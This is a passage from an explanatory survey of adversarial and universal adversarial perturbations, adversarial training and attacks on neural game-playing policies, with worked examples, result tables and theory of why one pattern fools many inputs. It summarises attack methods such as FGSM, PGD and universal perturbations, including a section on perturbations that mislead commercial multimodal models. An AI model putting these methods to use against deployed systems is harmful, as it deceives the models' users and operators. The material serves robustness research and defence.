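# Universal adversarial perturbations, universal adversarial training, and what they mean for sequential decision-making

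## Adversarial examples and neural policies: the background

An adversarial example is an input that has been altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. For an image classifier, the alteration is usually a pattern added to the pixels, often too faint for a person to see. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in deep neural networks in 2013, and many attacks and defences have followed. Most attacks compute a new pattern for each image. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that works on most images, and universal adversarial training is meant to make a network more resistant to such patterns. Both ideas come from image classification. It is much less settled whether they carry over to neural networks that choose actions, such as those that play games or control robots and cars.

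### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A neural classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. Its input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a grey image. Its output is one score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

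The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a network with parameters θ does on input x when the true label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. Training lowers the average loss over many labelled examples by using its gradient. The gradient has one number per parameter, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training moves every parameter a small step against the gradient and repeats this many thousands of times.

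The loss can also be differentiated with respect to the input x. This gradient, ∇ₓL, has one number per pixel, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Training uses fixed data and searches over θ for a low loss. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes for an MIT course by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), describes an attack as a search over the input for a high loss while θ stays fixed.

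### Norms and the perturbation budget

Without some limit, the attacker could replace the image with another. The perturbation δ, the change added to x, therefore has to satisfy ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖ is a norm (a measure of size) and ε is the perturbation budget. The two most common norms in this field are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel, and the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel at once, each by at most ε, while an ℓ2 budget limits the overall length of the perturbation but lets the attacker concentrate much of it on a few pixels.

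Suppose a toy classifier takes three pixels, each between 0 and 1, and computes the score 0.5·x₁ − 1·x₂ + 2·x₃. A positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". The image (0.2, 0.6, 0.3) scores 0.1 − 0.6 + 0.6 = 0.1, so it is classified as "cat". An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 darkens the two pixels with positive weights and brightens the one with a negative weight, giving δ = (−0.05, +0.05, −0.05). The score falls by 0.05 × (0.5 + 1 + 2) = 0.175, to −0.075, and the classification changes to "dog". This δ has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.05 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.05 × √3, or about 0.087.

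*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows why real images need a much smaller change per pixel than the three-pixel example. For a linear model with n pixels and weights of average magnitude m, the best perturbation with an ℓ∞ budget of ε changes the score by εmn. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Random changes of ±ε have much less effect because they mostly cancel out. If all the weights have equal magnitude, random changes typically move the score by about εm√n, which for an 84 × 84 frame is 84 times less than the best perturbation does. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough over short distances for the same argument to apply.

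A perturbation budget ε can be interpreted only if its norm and pixel scale are given. An ε of 8 on a 0–255 scale is about 0.031 on a 0–1 scale. An ℓ∞ perturbation that changes each of d pixels by the full ε has an ℓ2 norm of ε√d.

### Two ways to compute a perturbation

Goodfellow and colleagues turned their argument into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

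The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss, and backpropagates to get the loss gradient for each pixel. Using only the gradient's sign, the attacker raises a pixel by ε if brightening it increases the loss and lowers it by ε if darkening it does. For a linear model, this is the most damaging perturbation within the budget. For a deep network, the attacker is guessing that the loss keeps rising linearly to the edge of the budget.

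The guess is often good enough. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 (pixels from 0 to 1) made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. On GoogLeNet, a much larger classifier, FGSM flipped the label of a photograph by changing pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single large step with several small ones:

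xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Projected gradient descent usually starts from a random point within the budget around the original image. At each step, the attacker recomputes the gradient at the current point and moves every pixel by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to that limit. The method is called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on the 0 to 255 scale, for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Seven such steps could move a pixel 14 units, so the projection is needed to keep the change within 8.

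PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, and the evidence for trusting it is experimental. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the runs ended with very similar losses, although the perturbations could be far apart. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better, but acknowledge that an isolated and much worse perturbation could still exist.

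### Per-input adversarial training

The obvious defence is to train on attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM on MNIST, weighting the clean and attacked losses equally, and error on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left that error at 86% or more. But a network can learn to resist one fast attack and little else. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM images had no robustness to PGD at large perturbation budgets.

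Their alternative was to state the goal first, as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation gives each image its own worst perturbation, so this training is per-input. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters θ to keep the loss low under those perturbations. In practice, each training step runs PGD on every image in a batch, then updates θ using the gradient of the loss at the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem justifies using this gradient when the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for these networks, but in Mądry and colleagues' experiments the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily.

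The inner loop makes adversarial training slow. Each PGD step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary parameter update, so training with K steps takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, lists 11 forward and backward passes per batch for ten-step PGD, 2 for FGSM and 1 for ordinary training. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, report that training on CIFAR-10 took 5,418 minutes with seven steps and 780 minutes with ordinary training.

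They also found a way to train much faster. A single backward pass can compute the gradients for both θ and the image, so their program uses each pass to update both the network and the perturbation, and it repeats every batch several times to strengthen the perturbations. With eight repeats, training took 785 minutes, and the network classified 46.8% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack, slightly above the 45.8% from the slower method.

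Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, argue that min-max training has consistently withstood attacks designed to break it, and that adversarial vulnerability persists because this training requires so much computation. Their method removes the inner search for adversarial perturbations. They tested it only on MNIST, where it performs about as well as 40-step PGD training for perturbations up to 1.2% of the image's ℓ2 norm, but worse for larger ones.

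Heavy computation seems to be only part of the problem with adversarial training. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of 2017 had a clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images) of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training, and it was right less than half the time under a strong attack. Shafahi and colleagues' fast version of adversarial training lost just as much clean accuracy.

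### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker can read the model's parameters and so compute ∇ₓL exactly, while a black-box attacker cannot. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, reserve "grey-box" for an attacker who knows, for example, the architecture but not the parameters. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, call that black-box too. The broader definition of "black-box" is enough for most purposes, since the practical question is whether the attacker has the target's gradients.

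An attacker without access to the target model's internals can train a substitute model on the same task, compute a perturbation on it, and use that perturbation against the target. The perturbation transfers if it also works on the target. Akhtar and Mian warn against confusing this transfer between models with universality, which means that the same perturbation works on other images.

Mądry and colleagues measured both kinds of attack on their hardened CIFAR-10 network, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale:

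| Attack | Source of the gradients | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | The network itself (white-box) | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself (white-box) | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself (white-box) | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | An independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained on clean images only | 86.0% |

Accuracy in the last row is barely below clean accuracy. A defence that looks excellent against transferred perturbations may therefore be mediocre against an attacker with access to the model, so robustness figures should be reported with the attack setting.

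### From single answers to sequences of actions

Unlike a classifier, which gives a single answer for each input, an agent acts repeatedly in a world that changes in response to its actions. The standard model of this is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward for each such move. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

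A policy, written π, is the function that picks the actions. It may name one action outright or give a probability to each. How well it does over an episode, such as one game, is the return, the sum of the rewards, often with later rewards discounted:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a point scored 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point scored now. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to find a policy with a high expected return, learning from rewards instead of labelled answers.

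The value function V^π(s) is the expected return if the agent starts in state s and follows π. The action-value function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a in s and then follows π. The difference between two actions' Q-values is the expected return the agent loses by taking the worse one. In Pong, this difference is almost zero when the ball is at the far side of the screen, but large when the ball is about to pass the paddle, because the wrong move then loses the point. An attack can therefore change many actions and do little harm, or change a few and lose the game, so studies of policies report return as well as changed actions.

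### Observation and agent state

The agent seldom has access to the true state of its environment and receives an observation instead. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey by Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), uses it as the general model.

The Atari agents that recur throughout this literature are an example. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network that estimates the Q-value of every available action. The agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate. At each time step it receives one screen of the game, which the program turns grey, shrinks and crops to 84 × 84 pixels. A single frame is not enough to play from because, as the textbook *Deep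 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, it doesn't show velocity. A still picture of Pong shows the ball's position but not its direction. Mnih and colleagues therefore stacked the last four processed frames, so the network's input is a block of 84 × 84 × 4 numbers. This stack is the agent state, while the single frame is the observation.

Each processed frame stays in the stack for four successive decisions, moving back one place each time. An attacker who tampers with one observation therefore alters four agent states. An attacker who can write directly into the policy's input could alter the same frame differently in each of those states, which tampering with a screen or camera would not allow.

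### The first attacks on policies

*Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) used FGSM to change the actions chosen by a DQN on Pong, and reported that over 70% of the perturbations transferred to a second network. Its main attack, however, interfered with learning. Weeks later, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) became the first paper to show that per-input attacks ruin the play of a fully trained policy.

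FGSM needs a label y, which a game doesn't provide. Huang and colleagues used the policy's preferred action as the label, assuming that a well-trained policy is usually right, and computed a new perturbation of the whole stack of frames for each input. They tested this on four Atari games and three training algorithms. In many cases, perturbations with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.001, on pixel values from 0 to 1, cut the return by at least half. Perturbations computed on another policy reduced the return less, but still significantly in most games. DQN policies seemed the most vulnerable, but the ranking of algorithms is tentative because the experiments used at most three policies per game and algorithm and averaged each result over ten episodes.

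The smallest budget, 0.001, also somewhat overstates what an attacker can do. One step of an 8-bit image is about 0.004 on the same scale, so a change of 0.001 disappears when the frame is stored as an ordinary image. Only an attacker who can alter the pixel values after that conversion, inside the agent's own software, could use it.

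## What makes a perturbation universal

The attacks on policies described so far compute a new perturbation for every input, so the attacker has to see each frame and compute a gradient before the agent acts on it. With a universal perturbation, the attacker computes one pattern in advance and then only has to add it to each frame.

### The definition

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, introduced the idea for image classifiers. Let μ be the distribution that the images come from, and let k(x) be the label that the network gives to image x. A vector v is a universal perturbation if it satisfies two constraints:

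1. ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ
2. P over x ~ μ of [ k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here ξ is the perturbation budget, which most later papers write as ε, and δ is the share of images on which v may fail. With δ = 0.2, v has to change the label of at least 80% of images. A perturbation can therefore be universal without changing the label of every image, and the attacker's choice of δ determines how many are enough. The defining feature of a universal perturbation is that the attacker fixes v before the image arrives.

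The second constraint compares the network's answer on the perturbed image with its answer on the original. It doesn't use the true label, so the same definition can apply to a policy, with the chosen action in place of the predicted label. The definition also doesn't require v to be the smallest such perturbation or the only one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran their algorithm five times on GoogLeNet, with the images in a different order each time, and got five different patterns. The normalised inner product of any two, which would be 1 for identical patterns and 0 for perpendicular ones, was at most 0.1.

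A stricter version requires the perturbation to cause a particular wrong answer. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) defines the targeted fooling ratio as the share of inputs that the perturbation sends to one label chosen beforehand. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) reports analogues for text, audio classification and speech recognition as well.

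### Clean, universal and per-input risk

Counting changed labels is awkward for training, which needs a loss. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, set out three expected losses, or risks. With δ standing for the perturbation again, they are:

Clean risk = E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Universal risk = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of E[ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

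Per-input risk = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The universal and per-input risks differ only in where the maximum is taken. In the universal risk it is outside the average, so the attacker picks one δ based on its average effect over all the data. The per-input risk, which per-input adversarial training minimises, has the maximum inside the average, so the attacker picks a new δ after seeing each x.

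For the same network, loss and budget, clean risk ≤ universal risk ≤ per-input risk. The first inequality holds because every budget allows the zero perturbation, which gives the clean risk, so the maximum over allowed perturbations cannot be lower.

The second inequality holds because any fixed δ within the budget is also a candidate for each input's own worst perturbation. On each input, the loss under δ is therefore at most the loss under that worst perturbation. Averaging over the inputs shows that the expected loss under δ is at most the per-input risk. This holds for every δ within the budget, including the worst one. Mummadi and colleagues prove the inequality by contradiction from the same observation, that a per-input attacker can always use the universal perturbation on every input.

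The two risks are equal when a single perturbation is the worst possible for almost every input. Usually no such perturbation exists, because different inputs pull the shared perturbation in different directions. Mummadi and colleagues noticed that, in street scenes, perturbations made for one image weakened existing features, such as the edges of windowsills. A universal perturbation has to add strong structure of its own instead, because the attacker doesn't know where the edges will be.

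A universal perturbation can need to be much larger than one made for a single image. Mummadi and colleagues attacked an undefended network that labels every pixel of a street scene, and tried to make it output a false scene of their choice on 95% of the pixels. They needed an ℓ∞ budget of about 20 on the 0 to 255 scale when they used one perturbation for all images. Their figures imply a budget of roughly 3 when each image had its own.

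### A worked example with eight inputs

A linear classifier could add up an input's 100 coordinates and answer "A" if the sum is positive and "B" if it is negative. The attacker may change each coordinate by at most 0.1. Eight inputs, all classified correctly before the attack, have sums of 2, 5, 8, 12, −3, −6, −9 and −11.

| Original score | After one shared perturbation (−0.1 on every coordinate) | After each input's own worst perturbation |
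|---|---|---|
| 2 | −8 (flipped) | −8 (flipped) |
| 5 | −5 (flipped) | −5 (flipped) |
| 8 | −2 (flipped) | −2 (flipped) |
| 12 | 2 | 2 |
| −3 | −13 | 7 (flipped) |
| −6 | −16 | 4 (flipped) |
| −9 | −19 | 1 (flipped) |
| −11 | −21 | −1 |

The shared perturbation flips 3 of 8 inputs. Per-input perturbations flip 6 of 8, all except the inputs with scores of 12 and −11, which are more than 10 away from zero. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the clean risk is 0, the universal risk is 3/8 and the per-input risk is 6/8.

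No shared perturbation can flip the sign of more than three of the eight scores, because each one moves all eight by the same amount, between −10 and +10. It can therefore push positive scores below zero or negative scores above zero, but not both. Adding 0.1 everywhere also flips three scores (−3, −6 and −9).

Random changes of ±0.1 typically move the scores by only about 0.1 × √100 = 1, so even the input with a score of 2 flips about once in fifty draws.

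The example makes universal perturbations look weaker than they are on real classifiers, because it has only two classes. If half of the inputs belong to each class and a linear model classifies them all correctly, a shared perturbation can fool it on at most half of them. With a thousand classes there is almost no such limit, because a perturbation that drives every image to a single label changes the prediction on all images except those that already had that label.

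### The ImageNet results of 2016

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested six networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They computed one perturbation per network from 10,000 training images, then added it to the 50,000 validation images, which were not used to compute it. They limited the perturbation's size to 10 in the ℓ∞ norm or 2,000 in the ℓ2 norm, with pixel values on a 0 to 255 scale. Either limit is about 4% of the corresponding norm of an average image, whose ℓ2 norm is about 50,000. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changed.

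| Network | Fooling rate, ℓ∞ budget of 10 | Fooling rate, ℓ2 budget of 2,000 | Fooling rate of its ℓ∞ perturbation on the other five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% | 39.9% to 74.0% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% | 42.1% to 71.8% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% | 55.8% to 73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% | 53.6% to 73.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% | 39.2% to 46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% | 45.5% to 50.5% |

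These rates are within 2.4 percentage points of those on the images used to compute the perturbations, so they generalized well to new images. Even a perturbation computed for GoogLeNet from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled the network on more than 30% of the validation set.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called the perturbations "doubly universal", across images and across networks, based on the last column of the table. The description is fair to some extent, since every perturbation fooled every other network on at least 39% of images. But the rates are highest between closely related networks such as VGG-16 and VGG-19, and the rate for a pair of networks depends on which one the perturbation was computed for. The VGG-16 perturbation fooled GoogLeNet on 56.5% of images, while the GoogLeNet perturbation fooled VGG-16 on 39.2%.

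The wrong labels were very unevenly distributed. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph with an arrow from class i to class j whenever most images of class i were misclassified as j. The graph had separate clusters, and most arrows in each cluster led to a single label. The algorithm did not target these dominant labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that they occupy large regions of image space, which is one of several explanations for why universal perturbations work.

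The strongest later attack in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues exceeds these rates at the same budget, fooling GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 on about 90% of images and VGG-16 and VGG-19 on more than 96%.

### Why fooling rate and accuracy can disagree

Many recent papers report accuracy under attack, the share of perturbed inputs that the model classifies correctly, instead of the fooling rate. The fooling rate includes every changed prediction, even a change from one wrong label to another or from a wrong label to the right one.

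Suppose a network labels 80 of 100 images correctly, and a perturbation changes 50 of its predictions: 45 go from right to wrong, 3 from wrong to right, and 2 from one wrong label to another. The fooling rate is 50%, while accuracy falls 42 points, from 80% to 38%.

Either measure puts limits on the other. Write c for clean accuracy, a for accuracy under attack and F for the fooling rate, all as fractions. A right answer can become wrong only if the prediction changes, so F is at least c − a. The prediction is unchanged on any image that the network gets right both with and without the attack. At least a fraction c + a − 1 of the images are of this kind, so F is at most 2 − c − a. In the example above, c = 0.80 and a = 0.38, so F is between 42% and 82%. This range is wide enough that the two measures can easily rank a pair of attacks differently.

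A third measure, common in work on models that handle both images and text, is the relative loss (c − a)/c. A model that falls from 70% accuracy to about 26% has a relative loss of 63%, but its accuracy has dropped by 44 percentage points. A statement that an attack "cuts accuracy by 40%" could mean either a relative loss or a drop in percentage points.

### Current vision models

The six networks of 2016 were all convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Many newer models are vision transformers, which cut the image into square tiles and compute relations between them. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) notes in its review of the field that universal perturbations designed for convolutional networks have shown limitations on transformers.

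That seems to be true of particular methods, not of universal perturbations in general. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, tested many attacks on ImageNet, mostly on self-supervised models, which learn from unlabeled images before a final stage teaches them the classes. The detailed tables are in the paper's *Supplementary Material*. DINOv2-B, a transformer from a family trained on more than 140 million images, had 84.4% accuracy on clean images. An early method that uses no images lowered its accuracy only to 83.8%, while the original 2016 algorithm lowered it to 20.2%.

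| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under one shared perturbation (2016 algorithm) | Fooling rate is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3, transformer (ViT-B) | 76.7% | 2.2% | 74% |
| DINO, transformer (ViT-B) | 78.0% | 8.5% | 69% |
| DINOv2-B, transformer | 84.4% | 20.2% | 64% |
| MAE, transformer | 83.6% | 29.0% | 55% |
| ResNet-50, convolutional, trained with labels | 76.1% | 13.7% | 62% |

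The last column applies the bound F ≥ c − a to the measured accuracies. It is more useful for comparing these five networks with each other than with the 2016 figures, which come from a different group with its own settings. A single pattern changes most of the answers of every network in the table, and the transformers are not clearly safer than the ResNet. Averaged over all the universal attacks that Çağatan and colleagues tried, DINO lost less accuracy as a transformer than as a ResNet, but MoCo lost more.

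The transformers' scores in these tables under an attack based on singular vectors deserve little weight, because they look more like a fault in the run than a measurement. All seven transformers scored exactly 0.10%, which is what a network gets by giving the same answer to every image. The same attack lowered the ResNet-50s' scores by only about 6 to 12 points.

The averages can also seem to contradict the ordering of the risks, because they mix attacks of very different strengths, including one that changes a single pixel, while the ordering compares the worst perturbations within one budget. On CIFAR-10, for example, a network pretrained with a method called Barlow Twins averaged 23% accuracy under universal attacks and 32% under per-input attacks, even though the universal attacker is the weaker one.

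Çağatan and colleagues ranked eight ResNet-50s by how much accuracy each lost under attack on ImageNet, then ranked them again after fine-tuning, which trains an already trained network on a new task, using other datasets. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.88 for universal attacks but only 0.12 for per-input attacks. Eight networks is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that a network keeps much of its weakness to universal perturbations after fine-tuning.

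There is also evidence that universal perturbations transfer between different kinds of network. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) reports that a perturbation computed only on GoogLeNet reduced accuracy by 29.2% on GoogLeNet itself, 45.2% on ResNet-50 and 22.9% on the transformer ViT-B/16.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, went further with CLIP, a widely used family of models that learn to match images with captions. They optimised one perturbation, with an ℓ∞ budget of 12 on the 0 to 255 scale, against a pool of 64 public CLIP image encoders. They then tested it on nine encoders outside the pool, where the average relative loss was 63.4% on ImageNet and 75.6% over eight datasets. Shrinking the pool to 16 encoders lowered the eight-dataset average to 69.2%.

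The same pattern also worsened the performance of larger models that write text about images, though the effect varied more. It lowered the captioning score on one standard dataset by 64% for BLIP2 and 30% for LLaVA-7B, but lowered MiniGPT-4's score on one question-answering test by only 4%.

Attackers can do this to commercial systems too, without access to their parameters. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to make such systems describe any image as if it were a chosen target image. For each of 100 targets, they computed one perturbation from 20 images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. On 30 new images per target, the attack succeeded 61.7% of the time against GPT-4o, 56.7% against Gemini 2.0 and 15.9% against Claude.

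Those success rates depend on a lenient test. Each system described both the altered image and the target, and a language model scored how similar the two descriptions were. Any score above 0.3 counted as success. The average similarity for GPT-4o was 0.27, and its descriptions contained all three of the target's keywords only 9.9% of the time. Newer models have since replaced these systems, so the percentages describe early 2026 at best.

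An attacker also doesn't need to start from a large pool of models. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) describes a universal, targeted attack that was built from a single public CLIP model and misled many other models. In Lu and colleagues' tests, this attack was much weaker than their own, succeeding 17.9% of the time against GPT-4o.

### Noise, transfer, patches and backdoors

Random noise can also be a fixed pattern added to every image, but a universal perturbation is found by search. On CaffeNet, with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000, random vectors changed about 10% of labels, while the universal perturbation changed 85%. A fooling rate of 10% at that size is therefore not evidence of an attack.

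A perturbation can also transfer between models without being universal. Lu and colleagues tested an earlier method that tailors its perturbations to particular images. Without access to GPT-4o's parameters, it succeeded against the model on 93.0% of the images used in the optimisation, but on only 3.3% of new images. Conversely, the 2016 universal perturbation for GoogLeNet worked against that model on 78.9% of images but transferred poorly to other models.

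An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that covers a small area of the image or is placed as an object in the scene. Its area is limited, but its pixels can take any values, so an ℓ∞ budget doesn't usefully describe it. A patch is also universal if the same pattern works in most images.

*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) shows that a universal perturbation can work by changing only a small part of each image. The attacker had full access to the captioning model BLIP, which divides an image into 577 tiles. Making the same changes to the same 7 tiles (about 1.2%) of every image produced a caption of the attacker's choice 94% to 96% of the time. Spreading the changes thinly over the image instead required altering 25% to 35% of the pixels.

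The success of patch attacks varies widely between models. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and van Oers (2025) attacked four transformers they had fine-tuned to detect whether a picture shows a person. Success rates ranged from 40.0% to 99.97%.

Some physical attacks fall between the two categories. Mummadi and colleagues cite a semi-transparent sticker that an attacker puts on a camera. Like many patches, the sticker is a physical object, but it adds much the same faint pattern to every picture the camera takes, so in practice it is close to a universal perturbation.

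A backdoor trigger can look exactly like a universal perturbation or a patch, because it is also a fixed pattern that changes the output on most inputs. But an attacker creates the weakness behind a backdoor by tampering with the training data or the parameters, so that the network learns to react to a trigger of the attacker's choosing. A universal perturbation requires no tampering, because the attacker searches for a pattern to which an ordinarily trained network already reacts.

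## Why one perturbation can fool many inputs

If one pattern changes a network's classification of most images, the network must have some property that is similar around all of them. Some researchers have looked for this property in the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the scores of two classes tie. Others have looked at how hidden layers amplify small changes, or at the features the network uses to tell classes apart. These explanations overlap considerably, but some of their predictions differ.

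### Boundaries that face the same way

For each image x, let r(x) be the shortest perturbation, in the ℓ2 norm, that changes the label. Its length is the distance from x to the decision boundary. Its direction is normal to the boundary, because the shortest path from a point to a surface meets the surface at a right angle. In their 2016 paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues asked whether these normals are correlated across images.

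If the normals to the decision boundary near different inputs were unrelated, a small universal perturbation would be hard to explain. Let r be the shortest step from an input to the boundary. If the boundary is flat, a perturbation v must have a component of at least ‖r‖ along r to cross it. In d dimensions, the component of v along an unrelated direction is typically ‖v‖/√d, so v would need a norm of about √d·‖r‖. Searching for a better v would help little, because unrelated normals share no common direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate √d·‖r‖ at about 20,000 for most ImageNet images, ten times the norm of their perturbation.

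That estimate looks reasonable. A 227 × 227 colour image has about 155,000 numbers, so √d is about 393 and the implied distance to the boundary is about 51. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, measured an average distance of 64 for AlexNet, which is very similar to CaffeNet.

To measure the correlation, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed r(x) for many validation images on CaffeNet, scaled each vector to length one, and used the results as the columns of a matrix. The matrix's singular values measure how the columns spread over perpendicular directions. A two-class linear classifier's normals are all parallel, so only one singular value is above zero. The singular values fall slowly for random unit vectors but fell quickly for CaffeNet, which suggests that most of its normals lie close to a subspace with far fewer than d dimensions.

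They then drew a random vector from the span of the first 100 singular vectors and tried it on images that they had not used to find the span:

| Perturbation of CaffeNet, ℓ2 norm 2,000 | Fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Random vector, any direction | about 10% |
| Random vector in the span of the first 100 singular vectors | about 38% |
| Computed universal perturbation | 85% |

The span clearly matters, but 38% is less than half of 85%. Part of the gap exists because the algorithm searches for a good direction instead of drawing one at random. Also, if the boundary is flat, an image can cross it only by moving toward it. A random vector points away from an image's nearest boundary half the time, so it should fool at most about half of the images.

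Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) turned the idea into a theorem in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*. The theorem assumes that every image is at distance 1 from its decision boundary, that the boundaries are locally flat, and that all their normals lie in an m-dimensional subspace. Under these assumptions, some vector of norm √(em)/δ, with e ≈ 2.718, changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ of the images if the attacker may either add or subtract it. For δ = 0.2, the norm is 82 times the distance to the boundary when m = 100 and 261 times when m = 1,000.

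The theorem explains linear classifiers well because their normals span fewer dimensions than there are classes. In deep networks, the normals typically need more dimensions than there are classes, and the guaranteed norm becomes too large to explain the perturbations that attackers find. The 2017 paper therefore treats flat boundaries as only a partial explanation.

Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026) found a similar structure in neural networks that recover messages from noisy radio signals. In *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, they attacked these networks by adding the same small shift to every received signal. Let q be the gradient of the Gaussian-smoothed loss for one signal. They prove that the top eigenvector of the average of qqᵀ over signals is the direction that maximises a quadratic lower bound on the loss. The singular vectors in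 the CaffeNet experiment are also eigenvectors of a sum of this form, with unit normals in place of gradients. If the gradients are bounded and the top eigenvalue is clearly larger than the next, the error in the estimated direction shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of signals.

In one test, a shift along the eigenvector with 0.1% of the signal's norm raised a decoder's failures from one message in 50,000 to one in 340. A random shift of the same size raised them to one in 9,800, and a shift found by gradient search to one in 640. The eigenvector shift did more damage than the gradient search in all 24 combinations of decoder, code and noise level that Lei and colleagues tabulate. However, their proof uses a separate step size and sign for each signal, so, like the flat-boundary theorem, it identifies a vulnerable direction rather than a single fixed perturbation.

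The weakness seems to come from what the networks learn rather than from the decoding task. A shift computed for one neural decoder raised another neural decoder's failure rate from one in 17,000 to one in 880. The same shift raised a classical decoder's failure rate only from one in 15,000 to one in 11,000.

### Boundaries that curve around the image

A single step can fool many images if their decision boundaries all bend around them along the same directions, even when the boundaries face different ways. A step parallel to a flat boundary never crosses it, but if the boundary bends around the image, a long enough sideways step will.

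The main theorem of the 2017 paper makes this precise. It has these assumptions:

1. Every image is at distance 1 from its boundary. This only simplifies the formulas.
2. Near each image, a quadratic surface bounds the region that keeps the original label. Within a radius ρ of the image, any perturbation v with (1/α)·(v − r)ᵀH(v − r) + rᵀ(v − r) ≥ 0 changes the label. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the difference between the two class scores, taken at the nearest boundary point, and α is the length of that difference's gradient divided by ‖r‖.
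3. There is a subspace S of m dimensions, the same for almost all images, in which most directions are positively curved. For a random direction in S, the curvature in the plane that it spans with r is at least κ, with probability at least 1 − β.

(The paper prints the inequality in the second assumption the other way round, but its proof uses this version.)

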